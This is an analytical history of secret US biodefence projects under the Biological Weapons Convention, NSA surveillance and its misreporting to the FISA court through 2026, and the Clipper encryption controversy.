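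The Soviet government denied the radar violation for six years after a satellite found the station, and admitted it only when the radar became an obstacle to a treaty Gorbachev wanted on reducing strategic nuclear forces. The United States had made its demand publicly and could use satellites to verify the station's demolition. On biological weapons, the two Western governments pressed privately for a promise to stop, but without access to the military laboratories they could not tell whether Russia had kept it.

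## Undeclared US biodefence projects, 1997–2001

In September 2001 it became public that American agencies had been copying parts of a germ-weapons programme to study them. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) described three projects that originated under President Bill Clinton and that George W. Bush's administration intended to expand. The CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, the Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant in the Nevada desert, and military intelligence planned to recreate a strain of anthrax first made by Russian scientists. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal under the Biological Weapons Convention. If the work was a breach, it rested on an interpretation of the convention. The other parties had not seen the reasoning behind that interpretation, and some American officials who had seen it disagreed.

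### The bomblet, the plant and the anthrax strain

The CIA ran Clear Vision from 1997 to 2000. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet-designed bomblets, small bombs that release germs as a mist, and it wanted to know how much damage they could do. After its spies failed to find or buy one, the agency had a replica made and tested it at Battelle, an Ohio research contractor, using harmless substitutes for germs. Intelligence officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts and could not have worked as a weapon.

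The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a germ plant in a project called Bacchus. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) describes a laboratory in a disused recreation hall on the Nevada Test Site, where the agency worked from 1998 to 2000 and made test runs in November 1999 and August 2000. The project cost $1.6 million. Staff used equipment that anyone could buy and produced only harmless organisms. They wanted to find out how hard and expensive it would be for terrorists to set up such a plant, and whether it would give off signs that an outsider could detect, but the agency classified the findings.

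Leitenberg, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, adds that the purchases were part of the experiment, because the planners wanted to see whether other governments or other American agencies would notice. That gives an innocent reason for not telling other agencies, but it does not explain why the White House was not told.

The anthrax plan was part of Project Jefferson, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had run since 1997 to avoid surprises from germ and chemical weapons. That year, Russian scientists published an account of a modified anthrax strain that overcame Russia's own vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers against anthrax and wanted to know whether its vaccine, which differed from Russia's, would still work. Russia promised a sample but did not send one. The CIA drew up plans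 to recreate the strain but hesitated because it had no report of anyone turning it into a weapon. The DIA took over the plan in early 2001.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), held on the day of the disclosure, the spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that nobody in the United States had produced the strain, although the Pentagon planned to go ahead. Later accounts sometimes treat it as already made by then. Leitenberg reports that the department gave final approval in mid-October, and that the Army's infectious disease institute had earlier declined to repeat the Russian work because it might violate the convention.

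### Whether a defensive purpose is enough

The officials' argument had two premises. The convention permits defensive work, and the purpose of these projects was defensive, so the convention permitted them.

To support the first premise, they could cite the convention's exception for protective purposes and President Nixon's 1969 order ending the offensive programme. The order confined future work to defence but allowed "research into the offensive aspects" of germs where that was necessary to decide what defences were required. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* states that Washington interprets its duties under the convention in line with that order. But the order predates the convention by more than two years and binds no other country.

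American officials have also differed on what research the convention prohibits. In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who headed the Army's infectious disease institute, told the Senate that it prohibited research to make germs more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. Leitenberg notes that the Pentagon had to clear this testimony. In 1997 the CIA began a project to measure how well a bomblet spread its contents.

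The evidence for the second premise is fairly good. The tests used harmless substitutes, and the DIA planned to make a gram or less of the anthrax. But only people with access to the projects could weigh that evidence. A foreign government that found out about them would have seen a bomb, a plant and a more dangerous germ. Former Clinton officials admitted to Miller and her colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country already under suspicion had been doing all three.

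The United States judges other countries on thinner evidence. In 2005 the State Department assessed that China was keeping parts of an offensive programme, and pointed to published studies by Chinese military scientists on how germs behave in the air. Enemark sees a double standard, since an American biodefence centre was planning research on similar questions. Leitenberg had concluded in 1970 that people distinguish offensive from defensive research largely by what they already know or suspect about a country's overall programme. He concedes that this is circular. Soviet managers, too, had told many of their staff that the work was defensive.

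A defensive motive may not matter for the bomblet, because the treaty's exception for protective purposes does not extend to its clause on weapons. That clause bans devices "designed" for hostile purposes, and Enemark argues that the word refers to how an object is engineered, regardless of its owner's intent. A rifle used to stir paint, he writes, is still designed to fire bullets. He also cites James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. Leonard explained that the negotiators never meant to allow delivery devices for defence, because any country could then have built all the components of a weapon and called them defensive.

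Enemark's reading fits the text better, though it is not the only possible one. The wording gives the CIA some support, because the clause mentions hostile purposes and an agency that copies a bomb without its fuse can say it designed the copy for measurement. Leonard himself told the reporters that the research, as they described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". But if leaving out the fuse is enough to comply, a government could develop nearly all of a germ weapon as a study, which Leonard said the negotiators had wanted to rule out.

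The US federal statute on biological weapons, passed in 1990, exempts delivery systems held for protective or peaceful purposes, but the treaty does not. Enemark suggests that this difference could have led CIA officials to think Clear Vision was legitimate. An agency's lawyers can therefore be right that a project is legal under domestic law even if it breaches a treaty.

Enemark is less severe on the other two projects. He calls the legality of Bacchus "at best questionable" because, although the organisms were harmless and the quantities small, the agency had assembled everything needed to make a weapon's contents except a dangerous microbe. He considers Jefferson the closest to permissible because the strain was a known threat already described in a scientific journal. He is much more critical of later American work on modified germs that nobody else was known to possess, where the only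 threat was one a scientist had imagined.

### The lawyers and the White House

CIA lawyers approved Clear Vision before the agency built anything. White House staff learned of the project only when it was under way, and some of Clinton's aides thought the risks outweighed the benefits. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments. The review found no violation, and the work continued.

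The departments argued about it again after the tests ended in 2000, and this time they could not agree. A State Department official said the ban covered even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Another official said, "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb." The CIA maintained that it had authority to run such tests, but it closed the project in Clinton's last year in office. Pentagon lawyers later cleared the plan for the anthrax strain.

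Officials publicly disagreed about who had known of the work. Several former senior Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that the White House had not known its full scope, that the Pentagon had not told the White House about the Nevada plant, and that nobody had ever briefed Clinton on the programmes, despite his intense interest in germ weapons. CIA spokesman Bill Harlow replied that the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the relevant congressional committees on everything it had done. Clarke said that "all of the work" had gone through interagency consultation, legal review and congressional briefings.

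These accounts are mostly compatible. Harlow was speaking only for the CIA, and the former officials agreed that the White House had found out about Clear Vision. Clarke supported her general assurance with details about Jefferson alone, and even for that project she said that the DIA's director wanted further legal reviews and congressional briefings before the work began. The accounts do conflict over Bacchus. Leitenberg sides with the former officials, writing that only Clear Vision reached the National Security Council and that the council official responsible for chemical and biological weapons had not known of the other two projects.

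The former officials spoke anonymously and had a motive to disclaim projects that had become embarrassing, but what they described was unflattering. One conceded that somebody should have been responsible for checking the projects against the country's arms-control pledges. On this evidence, White House lawyers accepted the CIA's interpretation for Clear Vision, at least until 2000, while the Pentagon proceeded with Bacchus without asking the lawyers. Neither Clarke nor the former officials said whether the secretary of defence, a civilian, had approved the plant.

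### Missing declarations and the rejected protocol

None of the three projects appeared in the annual declarations that the United States made under the convention. Leitenberg argues that they met the criteria and that the government should have declared them. By his account, it declared only some of the projects run by the Defense Department and its contractors, and none from the CIA or the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. It also left out three large chambers for testing how germs spread through the air.

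The declaration form asks about facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefence, so a government can omit a large laboratory that does a little biodefence work. A report on a November 2000 meeting of British and American military officers about non-lethal weapons stated that the relevant treaties did not apply to the US Justice or Energy departments. It recommended agreements with those departments to pursue promising technologies that the Pentagon could not. Leitenberg calls the legal claim ludicrous, since a treaty binds the whole government.

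After several years of negotiation, the parties had come close to adopting a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. The draft would have required governments to declare where they did defensive research involving gene-splicing or the germs most likely to be used in weapons, and to open those sites to international inspectors. Battelle's laboratory in Ohio, which was to make the anthrax strain, would probably have been one of those sites. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, about six weeks before the disclosure.

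Administration officials told Miller and her colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Asked at the briefing whether there was any connection, Clarke said "Absolutely not," but she then listed "the information that would be revealed about our biodefense capabilities" among the protocol's faults. Her denial is true only if she meant that the administration was not trying to hide these three projects in particular. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Leitenberg holds the United States largely responsible for the lack of a protocol and says it acted mainly to protect sensitive and sometimes questionable research.

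The officials had other reasons too. They doubted that the protocol would work, they wanted to protect companies' confidential information, and many in both administrations feared revealing the country's weaknesses to enemies. That last fear is serious, but the disclosure is some evidence against it. When a reporter asked Clarke whether publication had done any harm, she said that not enough detail had come out to damage the programme. A government could presumably have declared the same amount of detail without damage.

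### A muted reaction and new reviews

European governments, which had supported the protocol, said nothing in public. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) quotes one European official as saying that the projects would "make it much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosure, followed by the anthrax letters that killed five Americans. In the Geneva negotiations, Germany and Australia defended the American programme, and only Iran and China criticised it, very mildly. Leonard explained such silence by saying that marginal treaty violations seldom become big issues unless some party has an unrelated reason to take them up.

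In July 2002 a senior Indian defence scientist announced that India had tested some biological and chemical agents, that it needed small amounts to develop safeguards, and that no convention prevented this. His reasoning was the same as that behind the US projects, though there is no evidence that he was following the American example.

Later work tended to follow the example of these projects. Tucker records in *Biological Threat Assessment* that federal spending on civilian biodefence grew from $414 million at the time of the 2001 attacks to about $7.6 billion requested for 2005. But the government became somewhat more open, and published its 2004 declaration online.

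Agencies also developed procedures for checking their own projects against the convention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009) describes these procedures as they stood in February 2008. The new Department of Homeland Security had the strictest. Its reviewers examined about 150 projects a year, generally before work could start, and considered whether outsiders might mistake a lawful project for a violation. The Pentagon had created a treaty manager in January 2001, before the disclosure, but each of its branches certified its own compliance under its own criteria. Projects there went ahead unless somebody stopped them. The intelligence agencies, whose bomblet had caused the most trouble, were still designing a common system. One of its guiding principles was that review "should not unduly impede or slow the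 research process".

Officials and outside experts at the 2008 meeting disagreed about whether one agency should have to submit its projects to another for review. Many thought this unnecessary, because colleagues in different agencies talked informally and would notice a violation. The history of Bacchus is evidence that they might not. Others at the meeting said that agencies have a conflict of interest in judging their own work, and proposed a formal joint review for the few projects that came close to a violation.

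Canada had gone further by briefing three security-cleared experts from outside the government on every military project in biological and chemical defence, including the classified ones. The experts visited the laboratories, could speak to scientists away from the site, and published a report each year on the unclassified part of the programme. But Canada's military biodefence research cost at most C$9 million in 2006, about a hundredth of what the Pentagon spent the following year, so an American committee would need far more than three people.

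## NSA surveillance and what courts and Congress were told, 2001–2015

The American biodefence projects needed no approval from outside the executive branch. Electronic surveillance inside the United States, however, has been overseen since 1978 by a federal court that sits in secret, and two congressional committees are entitled to be told about it. President George W. Bush nevertheless authorised the NSA to bypass the court from 2001. After its programmes came under court orders, the agency went beyond what the judges had allowed and repeatedly described its work to them inaccurately. There is no evidence that Bush or his successor, Barack Obama, approved the breaches of the court's orders.

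### The bargain of 1978

Project SHAMROCK, under which the NSA copied international telegrams, began in August 1945 as an army arrangement with three cable companies. The companies worried that they were breaking the law. The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975, reported in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* that Defence Secretary James Forrestal told executives in 1947 that he spoke for President Truman and that the government would not prosecute them. His successor repeated the promise in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked again. The programme continued until May 1975, when the defence secretary ended it during the committee's investigation.

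The NSA also searched its foreign intercepts for the names of particular Americans. In 1969 it formalised this work as Project MINARET, whose targets included peace groups and Black activists. Analysts had to keep the agency's name off the resulting reports. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, testified that about 1,650 American names had been on the watch list between 1967 and 1973. An NSA history declassified in 2013 showed that those names included two of the senators who questioned him, Frank Church and Howard Baker.

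Congressional investigators began with little information about the NSA. Snider, in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, recalls that journalists had exposed abuses at the CIA and FBI but nothing comparable at the NSA. When Church opened the public hearings, recorded in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), he remarked that most Americans did not know the agency's name. A House subcommittee learned less than the Church Committee did. According to the NSA's internal history, *Time of Investigations Part 2*, the only agency witness to appear before the subcommittee in open session declined to answer most questions, at the request of Pentagon lawyers.

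Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that officials who want to wiretap someone for foreign intelligence must generally show a judge probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to hear these applications in private, usually from the government alone, and arranged for Congress to oversee the results. Congress also made FISA and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance, and made it a crime for officials to conduct it any other way.

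Under this bargain, the agencies kept their methods secret from the public, but a judge would know what they were doing. The bargain depended on the judge receiving an accurate description, because no opposing lawyer was present to challenge an inaccurate one.

### The programme Bush authorised

On 4 October 2001 Bush authorised the NSA to intercept, without a court order, messages entering or leaving the United States when it suspected that one party had links to terrorism. He also let the agency collect metadata in bulk, which showed who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days. The CIA wrote the terrorist threat assessments supporting these renewals until the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence took over in 2005, according to the Intelligence Community inspectors general's *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance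 Program*, published in July 2009.

The White House controlled which lawyers could know about the programme. John Yoo, of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinions supporting it, and until he left in May 2003 nobody else in that office was cleared to know about it, not even its head. The inspectors general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer for this. Yoo argued that FISA could not limit the president's powers in wartime. A colleague checking his draft would probably have noticed that he did not discuss FISA's own wartime clause, in which Congress had allowed fifteen days of surveillance without court orders after a declaration of war.

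From January 2002, the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew of the programme. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees, and he later told the inspectors general that none of them had suggested stopping it. But the leaders could not discuss the briefings with their staff. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not evaluate the programme without technical or legal advice. Rockefeller put a copy of the letter in a safe.

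The strongest resistance came from the Justice Department, after more of its lawyers were given access to the programme. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, concluded that part of the programme had no sound legal basis. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the renewal. On 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme the next day, and Gonzales signed in the attorney general's place.

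Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several colleagues prepared to resign. Bush had known of the Justice Department's objection when he renewed the programme, but he wrote in his memoirs that he learned only on 12 March 2004 how large the revolt was and that officials were about to resign. He then agreed to changes, and the NSA suspended its bulk collection of internet metadata. The revolt forced the White House to find a better legal basis for the collection, which resumed after the surveillance court's presiding judge authorised it in July under a different section of FISA.

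The public first heard of the programme in December 2005, when The New York Times reported the warrantless interception after holding the story for about a year at the White House's request. Bush confirmed that the NSA was intercepting certain international messages but did not mention the bulk collection of metadata. The administration brought the collection of phone records under a court order in May 2006 and the interception of messages in January 2007. In 2008, Congress passed a law that codified key parts of Bush's programme, according to the Associated Press report *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, published by LEX 18.

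The warrantless surveillance programme was an authorised departure from FISA, justified by a secret interpretation of the president's powers. That interpretation stayed secret long after the programme became public knowledge. The National Security Archive was still suing the Justice Department for the legal opinions in July 2009, according to its *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

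### Phone records and Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the government asked the court to apply it to the records of nearly every telephone call handled by major American carriers, including local calls. Most readers would take the section to cover something much narrower, such as a suspect's hotel bill or car rental.

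The NSA argued that terrorists disguised their communications, so analysts could trace a suspect's contacts only by searching an existing archive of everybody's call records. It reasoned that because the investigation needed the archive, everything in it was relevant, even though almost all the records belonged to people under no suspicion. In return, the government proposed strict limits on access. An analyst could search for a number only if there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was connected with a terrorist group named in the order.

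The court accepted this on 24 May 2006. The order had to be renewed about every 90 days, and many judges together renewed it dozens of times, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases. But until August 2013 no judge wrote an opinion explaining why the statute allowed the programme, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) pointed out.

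Bulk collection under Section 215 was a departure that rested on the government's interpretation of the word "relevant" in the statute. The court and the intelligence committees knew that interpretation, but the people whose records the government took could read only the statute. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a database of domestic calls, though the government would not confirm it. In 2011 Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" when they found out how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. Secrecy rules prevented him from describing the interpretation.

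### The alert list, 2009

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA had been breaking the rule on suspicion every day since the first order. The agency kept an "alert list" of telephone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and its computers compared the list with each day's incoming records. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list on 15 January 2009 had met the standard for suspicion, according to the court's *Order* (2009).

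The NSA said that some of its staff thought the rule covered only "archived" data, which did not include records that had just arrived. Its lawyers had approved the procedure. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading of the rule "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record and so could have avoided the rule whenever it liked. He also noted that the agency said it handled its other collections in a similar way. If so, he reasoned, the cause was a decision to treat these records like any others rather than a misunderstanding of the word "archived".

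The NSA had also misinformed the court about the list. In August 2006 it reported that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the standard. Similar descriptions appeared in every later report, up to December 2008. An NSA lawyer had drafted the first description and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but none corrected it. The agency said that its lawyers and technical staff had used the same terms to mean different things, and that no single person fully understood how the system worked.

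The agency's account of how the error began is believable, because a lawyer planning to deceive a judge is unlikely to have circulated his draft with that request. The account is less convincing as an explanation for more than two years of silence, since anyone who maintained the list could have seen that most of the numbers on it had never been vetted.

Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts also searched the archive using 2,373 foreign numbers they had not checked against the standard. They did not realise they were searching the archive. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software, but between December 2008 and January 2009 two analysts searched for another 280 unchecked numbers. A review ordered by the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, found that a second automated tool, in addition to the alert list, had been running unapproved searches since May 2006.

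Walton concluded that the NSA had violated the limits so often and systematically that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". He also doubted the programme's benefits. The government reported that the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports covering 2,549 telephone numbers, but it cited three preliminary investigations as examples of their value. Walton wrote that merely opening an investigation did not seem very significant.

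The judge nevertheless let the collection continue, because the government had repeatedly told the court that it was vital to national security. But he required the NSA to get the court's permission for searches case by case, except where there was an imminent threat to life. In January the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) had asked who in the executive branch knew what was on the list, and had mentioned its power to punish for contempt. The US government (2009) conceded that its descriptions had been inaccurate and that the order had not permitted this use of the list, but asked the court to leave the order in place. Nobody was prosecuted, and the court restored the NSA's ordinary access in September 2009.

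### Domestic internet messages, 2011

The 2008 law added Section 702 to FISA, which let the agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. Once a year the court reviewed the procedures for choosing targets and for handling any Americans' messages collected along the way. The agencies were not allowed to intentionally acquire a message if they knew the sender and all recipients were in the United States.

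On 2 May 2011 the government disclosed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA's "upstream" collection, which intercepts data as it travels across the internet, captured whole "transactions" that could each contain several messages. If one email in a transaction mentioned a target's address, the NSA received the entire transaction, including messages between people who had nothing to do with the target. Judge John Bates wrote in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011 that the collection was "fundamentally different" from what the court had been led to believe.

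The NSA acquired about 13.25 million upstream transactions in the first half of 2011. It examined a random sample of 50,440 by hand and found 5,081 that contained more than one message. Ten of these included at least one message sent entirely within the United States. From that, the agency estimated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 multi-message transactions containing a domestic message each year.

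Bates asked about transactions containing a single message, which made up about 90 per cent of the total. The NSA did not provide an estimate, but said that purely domestic messages should be no more common among single-message transactions than among bundles. The rate for bundles was ten in 5,081, or 0.197 per cent. Applied to about 11.9 million single messages, that rate gives roughly 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or 46,000 a year. Adding the upper estimate for bundles gives the 56,000 that Common Dreams (2013) and other outlets reported after the government released the opinion.

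The figure of 56,000 is an upper estimate, and most of it comes from applying the error rate in one category to another. It is also small compared with the more than 250 million internet communications that the NSA acquired each year under Section 702. But it covers only messages that were domestic at both ends. Bates found that the NSA was probably also collecting tens of thousands of messages a year involving Americans, or other people in the United States, who were not targets.

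Bates wrote in a footnote that he was troubled because this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection programme. The first concerned the alert list, and the second concerned the bulk collection of internet metadata, which the court had approved in 2004. The government admitted in 2009 that virtually every record the NSA had generated in that programme included some data the agency had no authority to collect, although the government had assured the court for years that the NSA was collecting only what the orders allowed.

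Bates ruled that the rules for handling bundled messages satisfied neither FISA nor the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The government rewrote the rules to restrict analysts' use of Americans' messages and cut the normal retention period for upstream data from five years to two. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted the changes on 30 November 2011, and the NSA never had to interrupt the collection.

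Lawfare took a more sympathetic view, noting that Bates gave the government credit for disclosing its own error and that upstream collection was only 9 per cent of the total. When the opinion came out in 2013, an unnamed senior intelligence official also played down the episode. The NSA could fairly call the problem technical, since its equipment generally could not separate a bundle of messages when intercepting it. But its engineers presumably understood this before May 2011, and the agency had been collecting such transactions since before the court first approved the programme in 2008.

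Self-disclosure deserves credit, but the court had no inspectors at the NSA and could not have found out any other way. Walton acknowledged in 2009 that, given the scale of the phone records programme, the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor" it.

### Clapper's answer and Snowden's documents

At a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then, when pressed, "Not wittingly." Wyden's staff had sent him the question the day before and gave him a chance to correct his answer afterwards, but he did not.

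Less than three months later, on 5 June, The Guardian published a surveillance court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Over the following months, journalists used the documents he had copied to report on the collection of emails from internet companies, the monitoring of allied leaders and the agency's work on encryption. American prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and Russia granted him asylum.

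In a television interview that June, Clapper said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could, which suggests he had the phone records in mind and was trying to protect a secret. Later that month he wrote to the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" and that he had not been thinking of Section 215. The second explanation is possible, since the intelligence agencies usually discussed Americans' data in connection with Section 702, but it fits badly with the advance notice and the first explanation.

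Committee members could already learn the truth from classified briefings, so the answer mainly misled the public and legislators who had not read the briefing papers. Wyden knew it was wrong but could not say so. The Justice Department never charged Clapper, who remained in office until January 2017.

Snowden's disclosures, along with pressure from lawsuits and public argument, also led the government to declassify the court opinions by Walton and Bates in August and September 2013. Until then the public could not have known how severely the two judges had criticised the NSA.

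### The oversight board, the appeals court and Congress

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported on the NSA's phone records programme in January 2014. Three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. They reasoned that the records had no connection with any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the statute's requirement that records be "relevant" to an investigation would limit nothing if it covered every call in the country. They also noted that the statute allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

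The other two members, who had both served in Bush's Justice Department, thought the government's interpretation was reasonable and noted that officials of two administrations and many judges had accepted it. But according to *Watchdog Report Says N.S.A. Program Is Illegal and Should End*, a news report reproduced by TRANSCEND Media Service, all five members agreed on ten other recommendations, including deleting the raw records after three years.

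A federal appeals court in New York reached a similar conclusion on 7 May 2015, in a case the American Civil Liberties Union had brought against Clapper. Judge Gerard Lynch wrote for a unanimous panel that Congress had not authorised the bulk collection of phone records. The government argued that Congress had endorsed its reading of Section 215 by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011. Lynch replied that Congress could not have endorsed a programme that many of its members, and the whole public, did not know about. The judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional or order it to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating a replacement.

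Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which replaced the NSA's bulk collection of call records, on 2 June 2015. It left the records with the telephone companies and let the NSA request only those connected with a specific number or similar identifier approved by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It also allowed the court to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and required the government to publish significant opinions or summaries of them. The NSA stopped collecting in bulk that November. In 2018 the agency deleted all the call records it had received under the new system since 2015, because companies had sent it some that it was not entitled to have. It later stopped using the system.

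### Who approved what

| Activity | Who approved it | When the surveillance court learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless interception | Bush, October 2001 | January 2002, presiding judge only | December 2005 |
| Bulk phone records | Bush, then the court from May 2006; continued under Obama | Before or when it approved them | Confirmed June 2013 |
| Excess internet metadata | No known approval outside the NSA | 2009 | 2013 |
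| Unvetted numbers on the alert list | NSA lawyers | January 2009 | 2013 |
| Bundled internet messages | No known approval of the domestic collection | May 2011 | August 2013 |

Defenders of the NSA could say that it had sought and received permission for its largest programme from presidents of both parties, more than a dozen judges and the leaders of the intelligence committees. Obama exaggerated when he said, two days after the first disclosure, that every member of Congress had been briefed on the phone records programme. The executive branch prepared papers for all members before the votes of 2010 and 2011, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass on the letter offering them, so representatives elected the previous November may have voted without knowing about the programme. Still, the record is good evidence against the idea that the NSA began bulk collection without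 its leaders' knowledge.

The same approvals are a weaker defence of the compliance failures, because a renewal based on an inaccurate report does not show that the judge accepted what the NSA was actually doing. The judges had allowed the bulk collection of phone records because of the limits on searching them, and the NSA was breaking those limits from the start. Walton wrote that the intrusion on people under no suspicion would ordinarily have been enough for a judge to refuse the application.

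Neither the court nor, as far as anyone has shown, the president had approved the breaches in the last three rows of the table. An analyst who did not realise which database he was searching made a mistake, whereas the lawyers who exempted incoming data from the court's rule did so deliberately, even if they believed it was lawful. Calling both technical errors hides that difference. The result was the same for the people whose records the agency searched, and neither the court nor Congress had discovered either problem on its own.

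### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702, the basis for many of the programmes that Snowden disclosed, expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. The House had rejected a short extension the day before, by 218 votes to 198, after Democrats objected to Donald Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. The law's transition rules keep existing court approvals valid until they run out. The surveillance court approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a court order for each target unless Congress acts, according to the Congressional Research Service.

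The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress is mainly arguing over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. The bureau reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. In 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law.

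The official count may be too low. In its March ruling the court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals and records required since 2024. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the government should have published the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but had not by late October. Eight days after the judge signed the ruling, officials issued a fact sheet that credited the FBI with 98.9 per cent compliance and did not mention the court's findings. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding the ruling while it sought renewal of the law. The ruling was still unpublished in early December.

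Supporters of Section 702 hope to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office in January. Wyden and more than 25 civil society groups oppose renewal without a warrant requirement. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but warned that internet companies might stop cooperating.

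Some legislators have considered doing without a statute. Six days before the law expired, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging him to have the intelligence agencies identify what they would lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Bush had also relied on presidential authority in 2001, but this time the proposal came from Congress and was public before anyone acted on it.

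## The NSA and encryption standards after the key escrow debate

In the 1990s the US government tried openly to guarantee its access to encrypted messages and lost the public argument. Documents published in September 2013 indicated that the NSA later pursued the same aim in secret, partly by influencing technical standards. One of those standards came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. NIST sets encryption standards for federal agencies' ordinary computer systems, and companies around the world adopt them too.

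### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Under key escrow, the government can use a stored copy of each key to decrypt messages when the law allows.

In the early 1990s AT&T was preparing to sell a portable device that encrypted telephone calls. It then switched to a version with a different chip, known as Clipper, as Steven Lipner of Microsoft recalls in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The NSA had designed Clipper's encryption method and kept it classified. Two government agencies each held part of the master keys, and if a court ordered a wiretap, they would release what was needed to decrypt the tapped device's calls. In return, manufacturers could export Clipper devices with few restrictions.

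The public learned of the Clipper plan from The New York Times in April 1993. NIST asked for comments on making Clipper a federal standard, and 318 of the 320 it received opposed the idea. NIST approved the standard anyway in February 1994.

*Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) reports that NIST's own staff had objected to Clipper in private. In 1987 Congress had made NIST responsible for civilian encryption standards and told it to use the NSA for "technical advice and assistance". Two years later the agencies signed a memorandum that gave the NSA more control than Congress seems to have intended. It created a joint working group with three members from each agency. Either agency could take a dispute to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and NIST could not act on the disputed matter until it was settled. The NSA's members overrode NIST's on Clipper, but few outsiders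 knew this, so NIST appeared to be ignoring the public by choice.

Clipper also had a technical flaw. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could use the chip's encryption while denying the government the key. Clipper's opponents included Senators John Kerry and John Ashcroft (later George W. Bush's attorney general), the American Civil Liberties Union and the televangelist Pat Robertson. The White House had backed down by 1996.

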